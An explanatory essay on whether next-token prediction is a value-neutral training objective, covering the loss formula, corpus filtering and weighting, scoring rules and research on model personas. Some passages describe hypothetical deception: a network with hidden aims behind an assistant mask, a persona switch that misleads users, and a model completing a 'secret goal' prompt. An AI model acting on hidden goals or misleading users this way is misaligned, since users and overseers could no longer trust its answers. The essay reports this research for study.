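# Is next-token prediction a value-neutral training objective?

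## How pretraining works and what "value-neutral" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, most of it from the web. During post-training, developers then train the same network to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all trained this way.

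Post-training openly involves values because someone has to decide which answers are good. Pretraining doesn't require that decision, since its target is whatever text actually came next, so people often describe it as a neutral foundation to which developers add values later. The training objective may be neutral even if the text or the resulting model is not.

### One sentence in pretraining

Before a model processes a sentence such as "The strike was not justified," a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Common words usually stay whole, while the tokenizer splits rarer ones into pieces and gives punctuation marks their own tokens.

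At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The strike", the network might give "was" a probability of 0.5 and spread the other half over "ended", "began" and thousands of other tokens. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Each prediction uses only the tokens before it, so one pass over the sentence yields a prediction for every token after the first.

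The cross-entropy loss measures how far those predictions missed:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token that actually came at position i, p is the probability the model gave it in view of everything before it, and N is the number of predictions. In words: take the probability of each token that really came next, take minus its logarithm, and average. For three tokens of the example, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

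| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Minus the log |
|---|---|---|
| was | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| not | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| justified | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average is 1.77. Had the model given "justified" a probability of 0.5, the average would be 1.00.

An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights), whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. A second algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In similar contexts, the model then gives "justified" a little more probability and the alternatives a little less. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

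If the sentence had ended in "illegal" and the model had also given that word a probability of 0.05, the penalty would again be 3.00. The formula has no term for what a sentence claims, or for whether the claim is true or decent. The argument that a pure predictor takes no side starts from this fact.

### From the web to a corpus

The formula needs a text to work on. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. Developers turn such an archive into a corpus, the text that the model actually meets, in roughly six steps:

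1. Crawling software follows links and downloads pages.
2. Text extraction strips out code, menus and boilerplate.
3. Language detection labels each document, so that developers can keep some languages and drop others.
4. Filters discard documents that break simple rules, contain private or prohibited material, or score badly with a quality classifier.
5. Deduplication removes exact and near copies.
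6. Mixing sets how much of each source the model will see, and which sources it will see more than once.

Few companies publish the details of how they filter pretraining data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for one source, a crawl that concentrated on academic sites and paper repositories. The crawl collected 238 million distinct PDF files, of which 160 million remained after text extraction and checks for English and spam. Removing duplicates reduced the total to 156 million, and removing private information reduced it to 148 million. Further rules, such as excluding documents with more than 30 percent tables, left 108 million, less than half the original number, before mixing began.

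Pretraining on the full mix used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then applied the same objective to a smaller, more selective corpus of 100 billion tokens. About 14 percent of those tokens were example instructions or worked chains of reasoning, which the team included to prepare the model for post-training. A current base model, meaning the model before any fine-tuning, has therefore been trained on a good deal of text besides ordinary web pages.

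### What post-training adds

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In one version, developers train a separate reward model on these pairs, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In another, they directly train the language model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. For the largest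 Olmo 3 model, the pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, applied to the answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one small base model, Llama-3-3B, on two different datasets and tracked its stance on immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the share of neutral responses rose by 38 percentage points. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, it rose by 1 point, while the share of responses in favour of immigration rose by 15. The base model and the loss formula were the same in both runs. People generally agree that supervised fine-tuning instils values, so a formula without a stance does not guarantee a model without one.

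### Three claims under one word

Some researchers who want to change pretraining still call it neutral. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose writing values into the training text from the first token onward. They criticize current pretraining as "largely value-agnostic", meaning that the model takes in the voices of countless authors and commits to none. They expect some companies to resist the change because a neutral base model is a convenient platform for many products. But they also argue that pretraining already aligns a model, to a first approximation, with whatever values the raw text contains. These claims are consistent only if "value-agnostic" describes what developers intend rather than what the model absorbs.

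*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) bases the claim of neutrality on measurement. It reports political bias scores around zero for base models, calls them relatively unbiased, and finds that instruction-tuned versions sit clearly further left. "Neutral" is also used in a sense that has little to do with politics. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a view on which the network is like "a neutral simulation engine" and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. They present this as one end of a range of views and do not commit to it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against neutrality on the grounds that people mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so the probability of the next token already depends on the writer's values.

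These authors differ in whether they are discussing the neutrality of the formula, the corpus or the model. The formula is neutral if the loss favours no content. The corpus is neutral if developers assembled the text without value judgements. The base model is neutral if fine-tuning can freely overwrite any leaning it has.

### Neutral relative to an aim

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) defines neutrality relative to a system's aim, meaning what the system is for. A system is not neutral if any value from outside that aim helps to shape its output. For example, many photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes. A copier's aim is to copy, and protecting the currency is a value from outside that aim, so these copiers are not neutral, however sensible the restriction. The relevant aim is the one that makes the thing a copier or a search engine, regardless of what else its owner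 wants from it.

Many systems cannot be neutral by this standard, because their aims do not fully determine what they should do. A search engine, for example, aims to return relevant pages. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine has to rank two pages. One is a long page on how hurricanes form, with an obscure storm as its example, and the other is a short page on the famous Hurricane Katrina. The long page is more informative and the short one more salient. Relevance does not determine how to weigh information against salience, so some other value has to. Phillips-Brown calls this supplementing the aim, and it is unavoidable in such cases. Phillips-Brown contrasts it with overriding the aim, which is avoidable and happens when, for example, a search company ranks its own products above more relevant pages.

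Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in a given corpus. This objective leaves little room for outside values, since the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, regardless of the text's content. The formula is therefore neutral or close to it. But the objective does not determine which text to use, and a model can be trained to predict court records or fan fiction.

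Sampling the web at random would not make the corpus neutral, because the result depends on the unit of sampling. Phillips-Brown answers a parallel proposal for search engines with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. The Democrats have a one in three chance if the newspaper draws at random among the candidates, and one in two if it draws between the parties. Both draws are random, but neither gives equal chances to both candidates and parties. On the web, a draw by page favours sites with many pages, a draw by site favours small sites, and a draw by language would change the corpus drastically.

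In practice developers have a further aim, usually to build a capable model. Albalak and colleagues show that every selection method contains a function that assigns each document a utility and a rule that uses the utility to decide whether to drop, keep or repeat the document. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and chose the mixture with the best predicted results on a set of tests. It had a far larger share of science and software pages than the web does. When they changed the tests to favour mathematics, coding or question answering, the mixtures favoured those abilities instead. Such a procedure can be neutral relative to the aim of scoring well and still depend on a judgement about which abilities are worth testing. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that this holds for the whole field.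 In their view, comparing methods where data and computing power are plentiful looks like objective measurement, but it favours the centralisation of power and counts against privacy and the environment.

A developer could make the smaller claim that no *political* values entered the selection. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality and considers it possible, but it does not guarantee an even outcome. A search engine that weighs salience heavily will rank a little-known party lower, even if nobody intends it, and the party has grounds for complaint because other weightings were available. A corpus can become uneven in the same way. Conversely, a filter with an explicitly moral purpose might have no measurable effect on the model, so whether a choice rests on a value judgement is a separate question from whether it changes the model. A value judgement is also not necessarily a fault. Phillips-Brown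 gives the example of a search engine that refuses to return child abuse material, which is not neutral but is presumably right.

### What would count against each claim

We can test mathematically whether the formula is neutral. It isn't neutral if two texts that are equally frequent and differ only in what they express change the weights by different amounts. A biased model doesn't prove that the formula is biased, because the bias could have come from the corpus.

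Documentation is enough to show that value judgements went into a training corpus. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model with a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, describes filtering out prohibited material to produce a dataset that "aligns with safety and ethical guidelines". This shows that the corpus involved value judgements, but not whether the model would have behaved differently without the filter. Less obvious judgements count too. To remove private information from the Olmo 3 files, annotators had to decide which types of document people intend to be public, so that a conference paper with names and employers stays in and a bank statement with the same details is removed.

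The claim about the model is the hardest to test. Questionnaires given to base models are weak evidence either way. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models answered incoherently so often that the results were inconclusive. It could not rule out a political lean that comes from the pretraining text but shows only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) adds that its method places a model near the centre if the model responds to the format of the questions rather than their content. A score near the centre may therefore mean that the model has no position the test can detect, which weakens the argument in *Only a Little to the Left* that base models are unbiased.

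A better test is to train two models with the same formula on different text, give both the same post-training, and compare them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) by inserting short moral reflections into about 10 percent of the documents. After identical fine-tuning, the models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in a set of dilemmas, while the comparison models ranked learning and creativity highest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that models pretrained on text with more favourable writing about AI stayed better aligned than the baseline after the same fine-tuning and preference training.

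Neither result means that fine-tuning is powerless. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, the benefit shrank when the fine-tuning data did not match the character that the reflections had introduced. Bhatia and colleagues saw most of the WildChat shift on immigration within the first tenth of fine-tuning. Their experiment shows how quickly fine-tuning can move a stance, but it was not designed to test whether two base models pretrained on different corpora would end up with the same stance.

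## The argument that prediction favours no values

The loss formula has a stronger claim to neutrality than the corpus or the model, because a short proof shows that the formula rewards only matching the corpus.

### Why the best prediction copies the corpus

Take a single context, such as "The strike was not". Let q(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows that context in the training distribution, meaning the frequencies of text in the corpus as the model meets it. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss in this context is −Σ q(x) log p(x). Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) log q(x) splits it into two parts:

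−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the training distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training distribution q to the model's distribution p. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so the negative of the divergence, Σ q log(p/q), is at most Σ p − Σ q, which cannot exceed zero. The divergence is zero only if p and q agree on every token. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, and only an exact copy of the training distribution reaches it.

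Suppose the corpus continues "The strike was not" with "justified" in 70 percent of cases and "illegal" in the other 30:

| Model's probability for "justified" | Entropy | KL divergence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.39 |

If "illegal" had been the more common word, the table would be the same with the two words swapped. The result also holds for whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that matches the corpus at every position therefore matches it overall, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

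### A rule for honest forecasters

The mathematics is older than language models and comes from the study of weather forecasts. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the subject to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A rule is strictly proper if the forecaster can minimise her expected penalty only by announcing the probabilities she believes. She then has no incentive to predict anything else (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, and cross-entropy loss is the average of this penalty.

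Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance, and who announces a probability of p, expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which equals 0.7 − 0.4p. She minimises this penalty by setting p to 1, which means announcing that rain is certain. A language model trained with this rule would learn to put all its probability on the most common continuation, and a view held by 30 percent of writers would vanish from its output. The logarithmic rule would instead train the model to give that view a probability of 30 percent.

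Honesty in this sense means reporting frequencies correctly. If seven in ten writers in the corpus repeat a myth about the strike, the honest prediction gives the myth a probability of 0.7.

Developers could have chosen another strictly proper rule, such as Brier's, which uses squared errors and has the same optimum. The logarithmic rule became standard in language modelling because it is the only strictly proper rule that needs only the probability of the text that occurred, and there are far too many possible texts to score them all. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying other rules one token at a time. Replacing only the loss improved the models' translations and summaries, and fine-tuning two of Meta's LLaMA models this way also produced gains.

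The choice of scoring rule matters when a model falls short of the optimum, as every real model does. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a view accounts for 1 percent of continuations, and one model gives it 5 percent while another gives it 0.01 percent. The logarithmic rule ranks the first model higher, with a KL divergence of 0.025 against 0.036, because it penalises near-zero probabilities heavily. Brier's rule ranks the second higher, even though that model would almost never produce the view. Both rules are neutral about content, since neither depends on what the view is, but the choice between them determines which errors about rare opinions are penalised more.

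Base models seem to come fairly close to imitating human text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. A model that has learned how people reply should give human replies about the same probability per token as its own. The base models nearly did, while the instruction-tuned versions gave their own replies very high probabilities and human replies much lower ones. But these are averages over all tokens, most of which carry no opinion, so a model could pass this test and still misestimate how many people hold a particular view.

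### The simulator and its characters

The orthogonality thesis, an older idea in AI safety, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, adds a prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goal with any degree of skill up to the model's own. For example, predicting a villain's next move requires understanding the villain's goals but not sharing them.

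The essay therefore distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters and processes that appear in its text. janus compares the network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, physics governs every movement of the pen, but the failure is the student's. Similarly, a network can continue a speech by a slaveholder and then one by an abolitionist, and on this view the convictions belong to the speakers.

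A further argument is that pretraining doesn't reward a network for making the world easier to predict, or for protecting itself so that it can go on predicting. The text already exists, training scores each prediction only on its own accuracy, and no output changes which text comes next. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores actions by their results.

This is a strong case against the idea that prediction itself instils a goal. But the thesis is about what a model *can* simulate, and it doesn't determine how often the model will simulate one thing rather than another. janus left open what follows if the training text is a biased or limited sample.

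### From simulator to assistant

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to chatbots. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about how an AI assistant might behave, such as helpfully, rudely or manipulatively. Post-training examples then act as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that predicted their answers. For instance, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century author might. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which calls the model a simulator rather than a mind, describes the resulting assistant as a privileged persona, no longer one fleeting role among many.

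Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network adds aims of its own. What they call the operating-system view is at one end of their range, and it treats the network as a neutral simulation engine with no goals. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, is at the other end. On that view, the network has alien aims and wears the assistant as a mask.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between personas. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character has lied, but the answer still misleads the user. The network might also simulate an actor who plays the assistant, or a story in which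 a helpful assistant later turns bad.

These views differ mainly on what post-training adds, and nearly all are compatible with a base model that only predicts. Marks and colleagues mention only in a footnote the more extreme view that even a base model is an agent that uses prediction for its own ends.

They also describe behaviour that is rare in people and seems to count against their model. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Their best guess is that the network models the assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. They compare it to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions.

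An experiment with coin flips is harder to explain this way. The researchers wrote messages in which a user promises one task for heads and another for tails, and cut the text off just before the result. One task was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred and the other among its least preferred. A pure predictor should give each side about half the probability. In one example, heads meant a harmless task and tails meant a request for help poisoning a water supply. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It favoured its preferred outcome across 50 variants, even though it was completing the user's words and not the assistant's. The base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

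This result supports the view that pretraining is neutral, since the preference appeared only afterwards. However, the test is narrow because its tasks came from the finished assistant's preferences, so a base model with different preferences could also have passed it.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two networks. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks the default assistant would choose. The same probe partly predicted an evil persona's choices (a correlation of 0.24), although that persona's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15). Personas therefore seem to share some of the network's ways of representing preferences, even though the preferences themselves differ. The researchers found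 "no clear persona-independent preference attractor", whereas a single agent behind all the personas might have produced one. This is only modest evidence against the shoggoth view, because a simple probe can miss aims that the network represents in a more complicated way. It also bears only indirectly on base models, since both networks had gone through post-training.

### A copy of which distribution?

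The proof of neutrality starts from the training distribution, q, which developers choose. Kang and colleagues make this dependence explicit when they argue that minimising the loss brings the model close to the corpus, and that the corpus resembles what people say, "assuming the corpus itself is representative".

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that social data come from a true distribution that a sample could represent. What looks like the true distribution depends on which population and period one counts, and nothing in the data determines which period is right. They trained models to predict income from US census data, some on 2017 alone and some on 2014 to 2017. The two sets were about equally accurate for 2018, but around 10 percent of the individual predictions from their well-tuned models differed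 by at least 10 percent.

Höltgen and Williamson write about credit, crime and income, but their argument applies at least as well to text. "Human text" could mean everything people have written, everything they have published, or everything others have read, with each text weighted by its number of readers. Each definition gives a different frequency for "justified" after "The strike was not". The proof holds for all of them, as it would for a corpus of Victorian newspapers.

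Another difficulty is that observed frequencies can be a poor guide to rare cases. Höltgen and Williamson imagine three borrowers with the same very favourable profile, two of whom happen to default. The observed frequency is two in three, but no sensible lender would treat that as the risk for the next such borrower. Language consists largely of rare cases, because most passages longer than a sentence or two occur only once. After such a passage, the observed frequency of the token that came next is 100 percent. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would recite its training text. Developers don't want that, and it mostly doesn't happen because networks have limited capacity. A useful model has to treat a new passage as similar to some old ones, and the frequencies alone don't determine which.

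A defender of neutrality can avoid assuming a true distribution by saying that the model learns to predict a finite collection of text, the corpus. Höltgen and Williamson would accept this. They prove that learning theory works for finite collections. If the training sample is large enough, a model's error on the sample is close to its error on the whole collection for the vast majority of possible samples.

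But anyone who makes this defence can no longer claim that a model merely reflects how people write. In an example from Höltgen and Williamson, the Austrian public employment service answered criticism of a model for allocating job training by claiming that its predictions followed people's "real chances" as far as possible. If no such chances exist independently of the choices that went into the model, a low error can't justify those choices, and the people who made them have to defend them directly. Similarly, a language model's low loss can't justify the choice of corpus, because it only shows that the model fits that corpus.

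### The view a model gives most readily

Even if everyone accepted the corpus, a model that can express every view would still express some more readily than others. Kang and colleagues describe the target of pretraining as a mixture over authors:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is the state of an unknown author, including beliefs, mood and aims. The formula averages the continuations of every kind of author who might be writing, weighting each by that author's probability given the text so far.

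The prompt "As a lifelong union member, I think the strike was" suggests a narrower range of authors than "The strike was", but even the wider range is not evenly balanced. If 60 percent of the authors who write such sentences in the corpus support the strike, 30 percent oppose it and 10 percent are indifferent, about six in ten continuations will support it. Software that always picked the most likely view would support it every time. The spread of views is useful to Kang and colleagues, who want to simulate a whole population of users. But someone who asks one question gets one answer, which will more often express the majority view.

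Post-training doesn't remove every default of this kind. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. Since the prompt left the goal unnamed, the model apparently used one that was familiar from its training corpus.

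The defender can reply that such defaults come from the data, not the objective. If developers add more text by opponents of the strike to the corpus, the default changes but the formula does not. The derivation fully supports this reply, which is enough to show that the formula is neutral. But the reply also implies that a base model favours whichever view its corpus favours. For a given corpus, the objective penalises any departure from the existing balance, including one towards even-handedness. In the earlier example, a model that gave "justified" and "illegal" equal probability would have an extra loss of 0.08, and training would push it back towards 70 and 30.

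If the persona selection model is right, this default is also the starting point for post-training, and each example answer is evidence that shifts an existing distribution over possible assistants. The result on a given topic therefore depends on how much evidence developers supply and how relevant it is to that topic. For example, thousands of polite answers about cooking are weak evidence of the assistant's views on strikes.

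## How the training loss weighs one text against another

A model that minimises the loss matches the frequencies of its corpus, but those frequencies depend on the unit of counting. The unit here is the token, and every token has the same weight, so the weight of each text or writer in the loss depends on how many tokens they contribute.

### Long texts, copied texts and silent people

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 2,000-token essay against a strike, and twenty strikers post replies of 100 tokens each. In training, the essay has as much weight as all twenty replies together. If ten other sites reprint it, it has eleven times as much weight as the replies. A striker who posts nothing has no weight. A person's weight in training therefore depends on how much they publish and how often others copy it.

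Developers could average differently. For example, they could average the loss within each document first and then across documents, which would give a short reply the same weight as the essay. Any such scheme amounts to giving each token a weight w:

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / Σ wᵢ

Standard pretraining sets every w to 1. Averaging by document sets w to one divided by the document's length. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the text, and a weight of 2 the same effect as including it twice. Developers can therefore favour a source by changing either the formula or the corpus, and the best prediction is the same either way.

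When every weight w is 1, the formula still favours no stance, and each token counts equally. Longer documents therefore get more total weight, as do people who write more and views that take up more text. In general, no scheme can weight tokens, documents, people and views equally all at once.

### A corpus of 1,000 pages

In an invented corpus, 1,000 pages complete the phrase "The strike was". Of these, 500 are distinct forum posts that say "justified", and 500 are news pages that say "harmful". But 400 of the news pages are copies of one wire story, so there are only 101 distinct news texts. The two completions are equally common if we count pages, but "justified" is about five times as common if we count distinct texts.

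The developers can deduplicate the pages and apply a quality filter. The filter keeps each forum post with probability 0.1 and each news page with probability 0.5, perhaps because news is more polished. The table gives the average number of pages left and the probability of "justified" that minimises the loss.

| Corpus | Forum posts | News pages | Best probability of "justified" | Lowest possible loss |
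|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Filtered | 50 | 250 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Deduplicated | 500 | 101 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Deduplicated, then filtered | 50 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss formula is the same in all four rows, and each probability is exactly right for its corpus. The size of the loss doesn't help in choosing between them either. The filtered and deduplicated corpora allow the same low loss of 0.45, but one produces a model that mostly condemns the strike and the other a model that mostly defends it.

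The last row returns to 0.50 because the two steps happen to cancel out in this example, not because they are neutral together. The filter favours news pages by five to one, and deduplication cuts the news pages to about a fifth. If the filter kept forum posts with a probability of 0.2, the result would be 0.66. The original two steps would give 0.17 for a topic on which all 500 news pages were distinct.

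The starting figure of 0.50 isn't uniquely correct either, because it comes from counting pages. If 50 people wrote all the forum posts and 101 journalists wrote the distinct news texts, counting authors would give 0.33. Höltgen and Williamson compare belief in a true distribution to the "average man" of Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century statistician who averaged the attributes of a country's people and treated the result as the nation's type. In their view, the main difference is that the modern version is more fine-grained. A probability of 0.50 for "justified" is this kind of average, and it doesn't describe any of the writers, who all had a definite view.

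### Two groups and one probability

Averaging has a further effect when a model has to make one prediction for writers who differ. Suppose 90 percent of the writers in a corpus complete "The strike was" with "justified" nine times in ten. The other 10 percent write "justified" one time in ten and "harmful" the rest of the time. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it must assign the same probability to "justified" for both.

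The average loss is lowest when the model predicts the overall frequency, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A developer could instead minimise the loss of the worse-predicted group, which leads to a prediction of 0.50. The losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| What training minimises | Shared probability | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
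| Average loss | 0.82 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 0.47 |
| Worst group's loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the model could tell the groups apart, each would have a loss of 0.33 nats. When it has to make the same prediction for both, minimizing the average loss barely raises the larger group's loss but raises the smaller group's by more than 1.2 nats. Minimizing the loss of the worst-off group instead raises each group's loss by about 0.37 nats.

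A good argument for 0.82 is that it matches how often "justified" occurs. But the smaller group also has reason to object, because the model predicts its members far worse than it could. Minimising the average loss accepts much worse predictions for a few people in exchange for slightly better predictions for many, much as maximising total welfare does. Minimising the worst group's loss gives priority to whoever is worst off. Choosing between these objectives requires a judgement about whose errors matter, which can't be derived mathematically.

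### How far larger models escape

A model might have to make the same prediction for both groups because it is too small to represent the difference between them. A larger model could then learn that the sentence continues differently in union newsletters and business pages, and the conflict would disappear. But a larger model can't help if the text contains no clue about who is writing.

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how such gaps change as models grow. They trained 255 models on three corpora, with computing budgets that varied by a factor of 100. The gaps mostly closed on questions about academic subjects. For models trained on one corpus, the loss on humanities questions started 29 percent higher than on science and engineering questions and ended within 5 percent.

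Predictions improved for every country's English texts, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. In one corpus, Nigerian and Singaporean texts started within a point of each other, but at the largest training budget the gap with American English was about 5 percent for Nigeria and 2 percent for Singapore. Across ten varieties, the gap tended to narrow more, or widen less, where more English speakers had been online when researchers collected the texts (a correlation of at least 0.82).

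The size of the model caused these shifts. When Held and colleagues kept the model size fixed and trained on more text, all the varieties improved together and the gaps barely changed. They conclude that scale is "not a universal equalizer". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says that data may not be the main cause of such disparities. However, Held and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, and they note that how differences in loss affect users' experience is not well studied.

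One reason a bigger model can fall further behind on some texts may be that training uses extra capacity where it reduces the average loss most. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their weight. They mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's city of birth. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times in training. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share passed 30 percent.

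In a test with biographies of varying frequency, a model ten times larger could learn facts roughly fourteen times rarer. But models of every size still fail to learn facts below some frequency, so discarding some of the data can help. In one set of runs, a model had learned almost nothing about anyone. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies at random and showed the rest more often, accuracy rose to 37 percent.

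These biographies consist of random facts. A political view is easier to learn because many texts express it and its parts are consistent with each other. The threshold therefore probably matters more for knowledge about obscure people and places than for minority opinions.

More capacity doesn't resolve ambiguity. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify the dialect of a conversation. Short conversations often fit several dialects, and smaller models did surprisingly well on them by defaulting to well-documented dialects such as standard American or British English, which were often among the acceptable answers. Longer conversations contain clearer signals, but even the largest models kept some of this bias, especially when the true dialect was Canadian English. When a user types one short question, the model's prediction is still likely to be an average over many kinds of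 people.

### Training for the worst-off group

Researchers tried to replace the average loss before today's large models existed. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) began with a model trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. Its perplexity on reviews was 32, meaning that its predictions were as uncertain as a random choice among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on a mix of 10 percent reviews and 90 percent news had a perplexity of 43 on the same reviews. Training on the mix with the standard loss had improved predictions of news at the expense of reviews.

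Their alternative keeps a running record of the loss on each topic and gives more weight to the topics where the model does worst. A cap limits how far any topic's weight can rise above its natural share. When trained this way on the same mix, the model had a perplexity on Yelp reviews 5.5 points lower than with the standard loss. Its perplexity was also 4 points lower on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the corpus.

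To make this work, Oren and colleagues had to decide what counts as a group and how to find the worst one. If every sentence is its own group, the worst cases include ungrammatical junk, and training raises the probability of junk, so they used software to sort sentences into topics. Some topics are hard to predict even for the best possible model, and when they compared topics by ordinary loss, training concentrated almost entirely on long news stories. They therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss and compared the remainders.

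Whether worst-group training changes the prediction depends on how developers define the groups. In the earlier example, suppose they divided writers by age instead of by their view of the strike, and every age group contained the same nine-to-one mixture. Each age group would use "justified" 82 percent of the time, so minimising the worst group's loss would give 0.82 again. Worst-group training protects the groups that developers define, so it replaces one judgement about whose errors matter with another.

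### Adding preferences to the objective

Other researchers have changed the objective to make models prefer some content openly. An early example is Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They compared the standard loss with five alternatives on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding private information and following a style guide for computer code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the corpus, and the alternatives used the ratings in different ways:

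- Filtering drops the documents with the worst ratings.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence and otherwise keeps the standard loss. Users then start the model with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of badly rated text.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's term in the loss by a weight that grows with its rating, and a further variant adjusts the weights by how good the model expected the text to be.

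Conditional training worked best overall, and both weighting methods did poorly. With conditional training, the model's text had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 under the standard loss, and its ability fell little or not at all on most tests. Conditional training also did better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same ratings. The model still learned from offensive text but learned to associate it with the "bad" marker.

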